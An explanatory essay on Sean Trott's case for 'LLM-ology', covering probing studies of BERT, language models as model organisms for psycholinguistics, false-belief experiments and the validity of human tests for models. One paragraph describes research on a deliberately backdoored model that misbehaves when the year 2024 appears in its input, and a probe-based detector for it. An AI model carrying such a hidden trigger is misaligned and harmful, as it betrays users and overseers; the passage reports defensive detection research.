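# Sean Trott's case for "LLM-ology", the psychological study of language models

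## What Trott proposes, and why some doubt it is worth doing

LLM-ology is Sean Trott's name for the scientific study of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers both how they behave and what happens inside them when they do. Trott is a cognitive scientist who received his doctorate from UC San Diego in 2022 and opened the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab at Rutgers University–Newark in January 2026. He made the case for the field in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023), an essay from the first months of public excitement about ChatGPT. He argued that researchers can study these programs with methods that psychologists and neuroscientists use on people.

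A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. For Trott's example, "I like my coffee with cream and ___", it might give "sugar" a higher probability than "salt", and "soap" a very low one. The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that start out random and are set during training. Training runs the model on many passages of real text, and after each round of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. The calculation goes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, changes it based on other tokens, and passes it to the next layer. A chatbot is a language model that engineers have trained further, teaching it to follow instructions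 and using people's feedback on its answers.

### BERT-ology

Researchers were already studying the inner workings of language networks in the mid-2010s, but the work got a name only after Google released its BERT model in 2018. BERT fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of it, whereas the models behind ChatGPT continue a text from left to right. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and the larger has 24 layers. BERT outperformed earlier models on many tests, but nobody could fully explain why. Retraining it repeatedly to find out was too expensive, so researchers studied the trained model instead and half-jokingly called this BERT-ology. In 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*, by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, reviewed over 150 studies.

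Trott's example of the genre is Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (NLP is natural language processing, the engineering of programs that handle language). The researchers used a method called probing. They froze BERT's weights, ran it on sentences that linguists had already annotated, and kept the vectors from every layer. They then trained a small separate classifier, the probe, to use those vectors to predict annotations such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether "she" and "the senator" are the same person. The probe had access only to the vectors of the words in question, so anything it got right about their role in the wider sentence had to come from BERT.

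To locate the information, they trained a series of probes for each of eight tasks. The first probe could use only layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the second could use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top layer. If S(ℓ) is the score of the probe with access to layers 0 to ℓ, the gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1). The sum of ℓ × Δ(ℓ) over layers 1 and up, divided by the sum of Δ(ℓ) over the same layers, gives roughly the layer at which a probe starts to get an example right. That layer was earliest for parts of speech, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), so syntax was readable in earlier layers than meaning. The paper's title refers to the similar order in which programmers had arranged the steps when they built language systems by hand.

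The order held on average, but not in every sentence. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labeled Toronto a city. The label changed to an organization, the sports team, only after the layers where the probes identified Toronto as the thing "smoked".

This is now part of the field's history, and it is disputed. Rogers and her co-authors already reported it alongside a conflicting study, which found parts of speech most readable in the middle layers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that the neat separation by layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". For newer models, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax is encoded in earlier layers than semantics, and partly confirms it.

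### What the name covers, and why the weights are not enough

When GPT-3 and its successors displaced BERT, Trott broadened the name to "LLM-ology". He defined it as a research program on how large language models work "under the hood". It is distinctive in studying the internal computations that turn input into output and in comparing models with people, for instance by giving a model a classic psychological test.

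Trott divided LLM-ology into two branches. Behaviorist LLM-ology infers a model's abilities and limits from its outputs to carefully chosen inputs, as cognitive psychology does with people. His example is the *PNAS* article *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. Internalist LLM-ology examines the model's internal states, as neuroscience examines brains, and Tenney and colleagues' paper belongs to this branch. The phrase "under the hood" fits the behaviorist branch only loosely, because that branch doesn't examine a model's internal states. He thinks the branches complement each other because a researcher can use a model's outputs to chart what it can do, then examine its internal states to find the mechanism.

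An obvious objection is that there is nothing to find, because anyone can download BERT and read every weight, while no neuroscientist can do the equivalent for a brain. Trott replies that an explanation is a form of compression, so an account that simply reproduces the model is as useless as a map that reproduces its territory atom by atom. A researcher can use the weights to compute exactly how the model will complete the sentence about coffee, but cannot tell from them alone how it will respond to a whole class of sentences. Trott wants principles that hold beyond the case at hand.

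He makes the same argument about people. In *How I started studying large language models* (2025), he writes that "this is all neurons firing" explains nothing about what words mean, even if it is true, because it only moves the burden of explanation elsewhere.

The argument rebuts the claim that published weights settle the matter, but it does not show that a short, general account of a large model exists. If the shortest true description of a model's behavior were nearly as long as the model itself, LLM-ology could collect individual cases but would have no laws to discover. Researchers can rule this out only by finding such laws.

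### The sceptics' case

Trott raised the objections to LLM-ology himself and called them all valid. One is that models are replaced quickly. BERT was the state of the art in 2019, but four years later it was hardly anyone's first choice, so knowledge about one model may be obsolete when the next arrives.

Another objection is that language models are tools rather than a natural kind, which is a category that exists whether or not anybody has a use for it, such as gold or the honeybee. Nobody runs a research program on toaster ovens, because studying one would reveal nothing about the world except what its makers put into it.

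The last objection is that the work is too hard. Even the best studies explain only a narrow slice of the system's behavior. Probing, the field's favorite method, is also flawed, because a probe may find information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the design. Researchers train the model first and the probe afterwards, on a different task, so the probe's score shows what is in the vectors but not what the model does with them. A flexible probe may even learn the task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. Some probes with high accuracy had little left after the subtraction.

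Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this worry directly on BERT. They trained a linear probe for some property, found the direction in BERT's vectors that the probe relied on, and erased it. To erase a direction w, they replaced each vector h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which leaves nothing along w. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The figures are percentages correct.

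| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe | Word prediction, intact | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
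| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

By this test, BERT's predictions depend on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries, although a probe can detect phrase boundaries well. The dependency row is weak evidence either way, because the erasure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and almost any erasure that large would ruin the predictions. Across the six properties, how well a probe could detect a property had no detectable relation to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

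The result covers only BERT's last layer, and the model may have used the phrase boundaries earlier on. When the researchers masked the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, erasing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random erasure did. Still, the result establishes the sceptic's point that information can be readable in a model without being used. Tenney and colleagues had made the same point about their own work, writing that seeing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

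Trott thinks the objections are stronger together, and he is right. Each can be answered on its own. He notes that cognitive science is at least as hard as LLM-ology, but people have independent reasons to care how minds work, such as medicine. Knowledge that soon goes out of date can be worth having if it takes little effort to get. But someone who grants all three objections has to defend slow work that is unlikely to succeed, on an object of no interest in itself, for results that might last a year.

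### How far the replies reach

Replying to the toaster oven comparison, Trott concedes that models are not natural kinds but denies that this matters. Somebody knows how a toaster oven works, and its designers had principles in mind. If someone had hooked up a few wires by accident and found burnt toast, he supposes, people would have rushed to find out what had happened. He considers language models closer to that case. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* (2025), he returned to the comparison and made the point more precisely. Engineers know what they train a model to do, and how, but they don't know why it comes to do other things as well, such as tracking what a character in a story knows, nor which weights are responsible. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to puff out certain patterns of exhaust, and which turns out, to everyone's surprise, to be able to drive.

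Not everyone in the field accepts this. Trott mentions a reviewer who rejected the premise of one of his manuscripts, saying that we already know, more or less, how these models work. The reviewer seems to be in a minority. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, starts from the same gap as Trott: people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

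So the toaster comparison fails. But ignorance is a weak reason for research on its own, because many things that nobody understands don't need to be understood. Trott also needs his other reply, that these models are already in wide use. He says LLM-ology can help people who want to release models immediately find out what went wrong when something breaks. It can also give people who favor caution evidence for their position, and help settle disputes over what a given model can do.

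One case in the survey by Barez and colleagues supports Trott on usefulness, even for plain probing. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger, the year 2024. They built a simple detector from the difference between the model's internal states after "yes" and after "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the detector had never been fitted to the trigger, it scored inputs with the trigger above ordinary ones more than 99 times in 100. It would have been a good alarm without explaining the mechanism, at least for a defect that somebody had planted.

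Trott's reply from distributed cognition is looser. He takes the idea from Ed Hutchins, whose paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* treats an airliner's pilots and instruments as one cognitive system. A language model is likewise part of a system of people and tools. It learns from human writing, people read what it writes, and their habits may change in turn. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks artifacts are beneath study, since a cockpit is an artifact too. It gives weaker support to LLM-ology as Trott defines it, because neither of his two branches studies a classroom or an office with a model in it, and such a system is harder to explain than the model alone.

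His remaining reply is that models may inform the study of the human mind, because a system trained only on text shows how much a learner could in principle get from language. He puts this reason last in the essay, though it was what first led him to study models. He writes in *How I started studying large language models* that he turned to BERT and its contemporaries to test a theory of word meaning. This is also his best answer to the natural-kind objection, because it treats the model as an instrument, which, like a telescope, doesn't need to be a natural kind to be useful. It also partly answers the objection from speed, since a sound demonstration that text suffices for some ability would still hold after the model used to show it had been replaced.

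The remaining objection is difficulty, which Trott answers least in the 2023 essay. All four of his replies give reasons to want an understanding of language models, but no reason to expect one. Although he asks for explicit hypotheses, justified tests and modest claims, careful work can still fail to produce that understanding.

The better answer to the complaint about probes comes from experiments that alter a model's representations instead of only reading them. Researchers can erase a property, as Elazar and colleagues did, or copy the part of a vector that carries it from one input into another and see whether the output changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses for such experiments to test, and do not count probing alone as mechanistic understanding. The experiments are not conclusive either, because erasing a property may damage others,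 and a model that carries on unharmed may hold a second copy of the information. As a sign of progress, Trott points to induction circuits, components shared by several models that detect when the current token has occurred before and predict whatever followed it last time. He adds that their part in larger abilities now looks more complicated than it first did, and that interpretability "has a long way to go". The more general complaint, that explanations of small behaviors do not add up to an explanation of the system, remains unanswered.

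### Trott's own reservations

Trott calls his essay a cautious defense in its title, and he is cautious partly about whether the field needs defending. Universities and companies, notably Anthropic, were already doing this research in 2023, and Trott wrote that it felt a little like "defending Goliath". He wondered whether his energy would be better spent attacking the worst of the work, but he chose to defend the best of it.

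A deeper worry is that LLM-ology might give ideological cover to the people building larger and possibly more dangerous models. Trott sympathizes with those who want to slow AI development. In a footnote, he says that the risks, though uncertain, are numerous and the benefits comparatively small, so society should move slowly and keep a "human in the loop" in most, if not all, applications.

This is hard to reconcile with his appeal to usefulness. A method for diagnosing failures is most useful to companies that want to release their models early and repair them afterwards, and Trott explicitly offers it to them. If the method works, it removes one of the reasons for going slowly. He recognized this tension and admitted that he was not sure what to do about it.

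In July 2025, Trott wrote that he had started to move away from closed commercial models such as GPT-4 in his research. He still saw a use for them in a few questions, such as how people interact with AI products, but for LLM-ology he generally favored models with public weights and training data. This puts some distance between his work and the companies, but his reasons were practical: others can reproduce the results, and researchers need access to a model's internal states to study them. That post and a later one on whether ChatGPT is "grown" sharpen the scientific case, but neither returns to the question of how fast anyone should deploy these systems.

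## What language models can show about the human mind

Researchers who study what a single neuron contributes to vision usually record from rats, because the surgery is off limits in people. The rat serves as a model organism, a species that scientists study in place of one that is harder to study. Rats have a visual system, though it differs from a person's. Researchers who study how people learn and understand language lack a comparable substitute, since no known animal has anything closely comparable to language. Birdsong and the gestures of great apes share some features with it, but neither can show how a reader picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott suggests that language models could serve as model organisms for this research.

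Language models appeal to researchers because they are easier to inspect and manipulate than brains. A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across whole regions, which is much too coarse to follow individual neurons. In a model, a researcher can read the activity of every unit, or "lesion" the model by disabling some units and seeing which abilities suffer. Trott grants that explaining language this way will be extremely hard and may be impossible. But if researchers can't do it for a language model, he struggles to see how they would ever do it for the brain.

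### The distributional baseline

Trott thinks language models can help with two questions. The first is which internal representations lead from a sentence to a response, and in what order they become available. For example, does a network separate the bank of a river from a bank that lends money before or after it separates nouns from verbs? The second is how much of people's behavior with language could come from language input alone. Here the model serves as a distributional baseline, meaning that it learns only from how words are distributed in text. Trott considers it an advantage that the model has never seen a river, because comparing the model with people may then reveal what text leaves out.

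If a model trained only on text matches people on some task, language input is enough to produce that behavior, at least in one kind of learner. This doesn't show that people acquire the behavior that way, a caveat Trott summarizes as "sufficiency ≠ necessity". A child might acquire it through play, or with the help of something innate. The people who wrote the training text also had the ability already, so a model may learn to imitate their writing without sharing the capacity behind it.

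Trott lists several ways models are poor stand-ins for people. Children don't learn to speak from written text such as Wikipedia, and they hear far fewer words than a model is trained on. A model receives text already split into tokens, whereas an infant has to discover where words begin and end in a stream of sound. Training text overrepresents written English and the kinds of people who post online, and it leaves out signed languages. Companies also train chatbots on human feedback, which gives the models information that the distribution of words does not contain.

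Most of these differences make the model's job easier than the child's. When a model matches human performance, they weaken the conclusion, because a child might not do the same with less help. A conclusion based on a model's failure isn't weakened in the same way.

Trott underestimates how much language children hear when he writes that they hear about 10 million words in their first ten years. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, a 2022 paper by Trott, Jones and colleagues, cites estimates of 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten. His figure for a decade is closer to the amount for one or a few years. The correction narrows the gap between children and models, but GPT-3, the model tested in the paper, was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times the upper estimate for a ten-year-old.

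Trott also points out that psychologists already rely on an imperfect model organism, the university undergraduate. Most participants in language experiments speak English and come from Western, industrialized societies, so results from them may not hold for everyone. He concludes that such research is limited but not useless, and that the same can be true of research on language models. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect stand-in. But undergraduates have human brains and childhoods, so the comparison cannot show that findings carry over from models to people as well as they do from students to other people.

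### Chomsky's objection

One question Trott wants to test with the baseline is whether part of grammar is innate. Noam Chomsky argued that the language a child hears is too sparse to account for what the child comes to know, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus argument. Trott proposes training a model on a "developmentally realistic" amount of language. If the model learns syntax and some semantics, the stimulus is not as poor as Chomsky argued.

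Chomsky denies that language models can be useful models of language or of how people acquire it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond to a recent version of his position by Bolhuis and co-authors. On that view, language models are "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic systems that need vast amounts of data and analyze strings of words, while the human mind has an internal system that generates hierarchical structures.

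Trott thinks Chomsky is wrong, because models provide an empirical test of how much structure a learner can extract from statistical regularities. This brief reply works at least against the claim that nothing could learn grammar from a child's input without innate grammatical knowledge. Any learner that did so would be a counterexample, however little it resembled a brain. Futrell and Mahowald add that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings. Children learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound.

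Futrell and Mahowald are more careful than Trott about what a model's success at learning language would prove. Trott describes models as having no innate knowledge of language, but every network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. One such bias favors languages in which words that help predict each other stand close together, as they tend to in real languages. Futrell and Mahowald therefore think models refute the view that innate biases must be specific to language and must rule out some grammars absolutely, but don't refute innate biases altogether.

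Critics also object that a model could learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, as readily as real ones. In experiments by Kallini and colleagues, however, models learned English more easily than any of the impossible variants tested. People may not always find impossible languages harder to learn. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

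A model's training input must still be realistic, and GPT-3's is far from it. Researchers can meet this requirement by training small models themselves. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train one at home costs about 36 cents.

### Testing what a reader knows about someone else's beliefs

Trott's own experiments concern a different ability, reasoning about what other people believe. Some psychologists think humans evolved a dedicated mechanism for it, while others think children develop it partly through language, for instance by learning verbs such as "know" and "believe". The usual test is the false belief task, which measures whether someone can keep track of another person's belief after it has stopped being true. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave a version to children in the early 1980s. None of the three-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to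 six and 86% of those aged six to nine, as Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*.

In one passage by Trott and his co-authors, Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. While he is in the kitchen, Anna moves the book to the basket. Sean then comes back and wants to continue reading. The passage ends "Sean thinks the book is in the", with the last word missing. The right word is "box", because Sean did not see Anna move the book. In the matching true-belief version, he watches Anna move the book before he leaves the room, so the right word is "basket".

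A person fills in the word. For a model, the researchers compare the probabilities of the two candidates:

log odds = ln(p(start) / p(end))

Here "start" is the object's first location and "end" is its last. Suppose a model gives "box" (the start) a probability of 0.30 and "basket" (the end) 0.10, both invented numbers. The log odds are ln 3, about 1.1. A positive value means the model gives the start location a higher probability, which is the correct answer if Sean missed the move and the wrong one if he saw it.

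The measure can also detect an influence that accuracy misses. Suppose the same model gives "box" a probability of 0.25 and "basket" 0.15 in the true-belief version. The log odds fall to about 0.5. "Box" is still more probable, so the answer counts as wrong, but what Sean saw has shifted the probabilities in the right direction. If such shifts are consistent across passages, the researchers call the model sensitive to the character's knowledge. Whether that sensitivity amounts to reasoning about beliefs is a separate dispute.

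Trott and colleagues first used the task on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 stories, 192 passages in all, so that the order in which the locations appeared did not predict the answer. GPT-3's responses were sensitive to what the character knew, and it chose correctly on 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people.

The human accuracy of 82.7% comes from 613 of the 1,156 people the researchers recruited online. They excluded the rest mainly for misreporting where the object was at the start or end of the story. When they kept everyone who had named either location, human accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. However, they had chosen the stricter rule in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that those people had not read the story. The 82.7% is therefore a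 reasonable figure for attentive readers, but not for everyone who took part.

The other complication is that OpenAI had further trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. When the models had to produce a word, the instruction-trained version scored 73.4%, while the largest version trained only on text scored 60.4%. Some of the success may therefore have come from something other than the statistics of language.

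### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 models, using the same 192 passages and the answers of the same 613 people. The models come from five families and are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Some had instruction training and others did not, so the study can address the doubt about GPT-3.

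Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models were variants of OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, including the version without instruction training. They reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, with 13 billion weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Across the sample, neither instruction training nor the amount of training text predicted accuracy once the researchers accounted for model size.

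Larger models tended to score higher, with a tenfold increase in the number of weights associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. The trend was uneven. OLMo 2 13B beat models more than twice its size, and the best score in a supplementary test of seven larger models, most of them with 70 billion weights or more, was 73.4%. The responses of all seven varied with what the character knew.

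The researchers then asked whether any model could account for the human answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds for the same passage, along with features of its wording. Then they added whether the character had seen the object move. This improved the predictions a great deal for every model, so the models' log odds did not fully capture how this fact affects human readers.

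That test is strict, since a model that tracked human answers well but with some noise would also leave something unexplained, but a simpler comparison gives the same result. How often people chose the start location differed more between false-belief and true-belief passages than it did for any of the 41 models. Even the model whose log odds best matched the human answers explained only 26% of the variation in those answers across passages.

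### The effect of "thinks"

Half the passages ended with a statement of belief, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the other half with an action, such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". GPT-3 had favored the start location when the sentence contained "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The earlier paper reported this but did not examine whether people do the same. In the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues returned to the human data and found that people show the same tendency.

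The reason is probably how people use the verb. Someone who says "John knows the book is in the box" is also claiming that the book is there. Saying "John thinks the book is in the box" doesn't imply this, and may hint that John is wrong, because "knows" would often be a better choice for a speaker who shared his belief. A reader who has seen many such sentences could come to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs.

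Trott and colleagues treat the effect of "thinks" differently from the main effect because people were at the 49th percentile of the models for "thinks", while what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. The researchers conclude that language statistics are in principle enough to produce the average human effect of "thinks", but have not been shown to be enough to produce the human response to a character's knowledge. They suggest that the verb's association is a convention a learner can pick up from usage, whereas working out what the character knows may require keeping track of who was where, and when.

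The finding is a small success for the model-organism idea, because a model's odd behavior led researchers to an effect in people that they had not been looking for. The claim of sufficiency is less secure. The models varied so widely that landing in the middle of them was not very demanding, and the effect grew with model size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages, found a much more lopsided pattern in models than in people. OLMo 2 13B, at the end of its main training on text, got these percentages right:

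| | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| Character did not see the move | 94 | 54 |
| Character saw the move | 19 | 90 |

Here the word "thinks" often overrode the story. The statistics of language can clearly produce an effect like the human one, but a capable system that learns from text may also show a much stronger effect than people do.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also directly changed the internal states of a smaller OLMo 2 model, which nobody could do to a person. They computed the difference between the model's states for passages with "thinks" and for the same passages with an action verb. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed a story they had not used to compute it. Accuracy rose when they added it on false-belief passages without "thinks" and when they subtracted it on true-belief passages with "thinks". Trott hopes to get this kind of causal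 evidence from model organisms. However, it explains an effect in the model and gives only a hypothesis about why people show a similar one.

### Is language insufficient, or only these learners?

The results from the 41 models reveal little about what AI could do by late 2026. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models because their makers don't disclose how they trained them, and acknowledged that such models would plausibly do better. Findings on GPT-4 were already mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which it performed at human level on false-belief tasks and another in which it scored about 10 points below that.

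More recent models do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude and other "reasoning" models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. These handled altered versions of the stories better than earlier models did. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play games in which winning depends on anticipating an opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, it did better than people.

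A model that does well on stories may still do poorly when it has to act. *EnactToM* (2026) gave models tasks that depend on what others know, and several scored much higher on direct questions about beliefs than on the tasks. Even so, the ceiling near 75% on a set of short stories applies to the models in Trott's sample, not to AI in general.

These results do not show that language is sufficient either, because GPT-5's makers trained it with rewards as well as on text, and outsiders don't know everything that went into it. But de Haan and colleagues attribute the gains to greater reliability in finding the right answer, not to a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. If they are right, much of the ability may already be present after training on text, and a test that measures only the probability of the next word, with no room for intermediate steps, may understate it. Nobody has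 shown this for the models in Trott's sample.

A learner's failure is also weaker evidence than its success. One text-trained learner that matches people is enough to show that text can suffice, but a learner that falls short shows only that this learner, with this training, did not succeed. Futrell and Mahowald describe an example from grammar, in which researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, although the correct rule depends on sentence structure. Later researchers kept the same data but changed what the network had to predict, and it learned the structural rule, which showed that the data already contained the necessary information.

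Trott and his co-authors have become more cautious on this point. In 2022 they wrote that "other mechanisms are also responsible" for the human ability. In the abstract of a talk in February 2026, Trott (2026) called language statistics "(currently) insufficient". He concedes a good deal with "currently", since it is mostly the models that improve from year to year. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) say only that linguistic input was insufficient for robust performance in the particular models they studied, which is as much as the evidence supports.

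Their study does strengthen a different conclusion, that people need far less language than models do. They followed models through training and found that accuracy rose above chance only in models that were both large enough and trained on enough text. By then the models had seen orders of magnitude more language than a person meets in a lifetime. People must therefore either learn better from language or draw on something else. Trott and colleagues name physical experience, social interaction and innate constraints as candidates, and suggest building each into a model's training or design to see which narrows the gap between models and people. If a better learner closed the gap on text alone, that would show that language is sufficient. Trott's original conclusion would look much stronger if models closed it only when they also had experience of the world or of other people.

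## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Comparing models with people on the false belief task makes sense only if the task measures the same ability in both. One possible mistake is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that lacks them, as when an observer concludes that a model understands people because it passed a test about beliefs. Another is anthropocentrism, which means treating the human mind as the only standard, so that an ability counts only if it resembles ours. Researchers can make both mistakes in one study by choosing a test because people take it and then interpreting a model's score as they would a person's.

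Trott calls anthropocentrism a "trap" at the end of *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*. He doesn't use the word "anthropomorphism" there, but he addresses that problem by asking how much we can conclude about a model's abilities from its behavior.

### What a test has to show

Psychologists can't observe an ability such as working memory directly, so they infer it from test scores. They call such an ability a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. A vocabulary test in tiny print, for example, would have less construct validity because it would partly measure eyesight.

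Trott says anyone who tests a model should state exactly what ability they are measuring, justify the test as a way of measuring it, and claim no more than the result supports. He adds that "you can't escape construct validity", which is also the title of a separate post (Trott, 2023). He says these questions come up whether or not a study addresses them, though people will disagree about the answers.

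Trott gives the example of screenshots of single ChatGPT exchanges, which people were posting in early 2023 as proof that it was brilliant or stupid. In one, ChatGPT praised the benefits of eating crushed glass. That exchange might bear on whether ChatGPT knows that glass is dangerous or on whether it goes along with absurd requests, and the screenshot alone isn't enough to tell which. It also doesn't show how often ChatGPT would answer that way, though it does refute the claim that ChatGPT never praises eating glass. Trott thinks a screenshot can be informative but can hardly ever settle anything except a very narrow hypothesis.

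Published tests have similar faults. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Hafner and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, their tasks and how they scored answers, and concluded that these problems undermined the resulting claims.

Trott describes himself as a "duck tester", after the saying that whatever walks and quacks like a duck probably is one. A duck tester judges what a system can do by its behavior and has to accept that evidence no matter who collected it, so Trott can't simply dismiss the screenshots as unscientific. He concedes that they are behaviorist LLM-ology of a sort. His position also makes it hard to dismiss a success merely because a machine produced it, and it requires him to say how much behavioral evidence is enough.

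### The case against human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's score on a human test is not, by itself, strong evidence of a human-like trait. They call treating it as such an "ontological error". They point out that a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

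Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They write questions for a particular population, try them on a sample of it, and keep those whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. Then they check whether the scores predict behavior. In a simple version of the underlying model, the answer to question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects it, α_i is a constant and ε_i is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from people. If λ_i is different for language models, the same total score means something different. A test has measurement invariance when test-takers with the same level of the trait show the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test for this before they compare models with people.

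A human-looking score does not show that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. On one standard personality questionnaire, people's average scores for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the questions are reversed, so strongly agreeing with "I am quiet" counts as 1 instead of 5 for being outgoing. A program that strongly agreed with everything would therefore score (5 + 1)/2 = 3, much like a fairly ordinary person.

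The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extends the criticism from traits to abilities in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Tests for people rely on assumptions that don't hold for a system that can memorize vast amounts of text, piece answers together from similar questions, or exploit patterns that no person would notice. She and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles like these. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse.

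These are good reasons to distrust a score that nobody has checked, but the charge of ontological error goes further than the evidence. The heart monitor example works because everyone knows that a robot arm has no heart, but people still dispute whether a model keeps track of beliefs. Sühr and colleagues themselves grant that nobody can prove models lack personality.

Measurement invariance is also a demanding standard. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute over it in *GYROval*. They cite researchers who consider the strict version too restrictive even for comparing human cultures, and others who reply that ignoring invariance distorts the results. A test that doesn't meet the standard for models may not meet it for some groups of people either.

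### Agreeing with opposite statements

For personality tests, at least, there is now direct evidence that the critics are right. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the results with large human samples. They described each answer as

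x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait. The value of k is +1 for an ordinary question and −1 for a reversed one, b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale whatever the question, and ε is noise.

Suppose a calm person answers 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool", on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between the answers gives a trait score of 3 + (2 − 4)/2 = 2, a low tendency to worry. Their average gives a bias of (2 + 4)/2 − 3 = 0. A model that answers 4 to both gets a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1.

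The real models behaved much like this invented one. People who agreed more with the ordinary statements tended to agree less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Among models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, meaning that models that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with their opposites. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

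*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that models tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so eagerness to please doesn't explain the bias. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which matched the median person on two of the five traits.

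Cronbach's alpha, a standard check on a test's quality, would not have revealed the problem. It rises when answers to different questions are correlated, and psychologists usually take a high value as a sign that the questions measure the same trait. For models, it reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed questions, but their answers were barely correlated on balanced scales.

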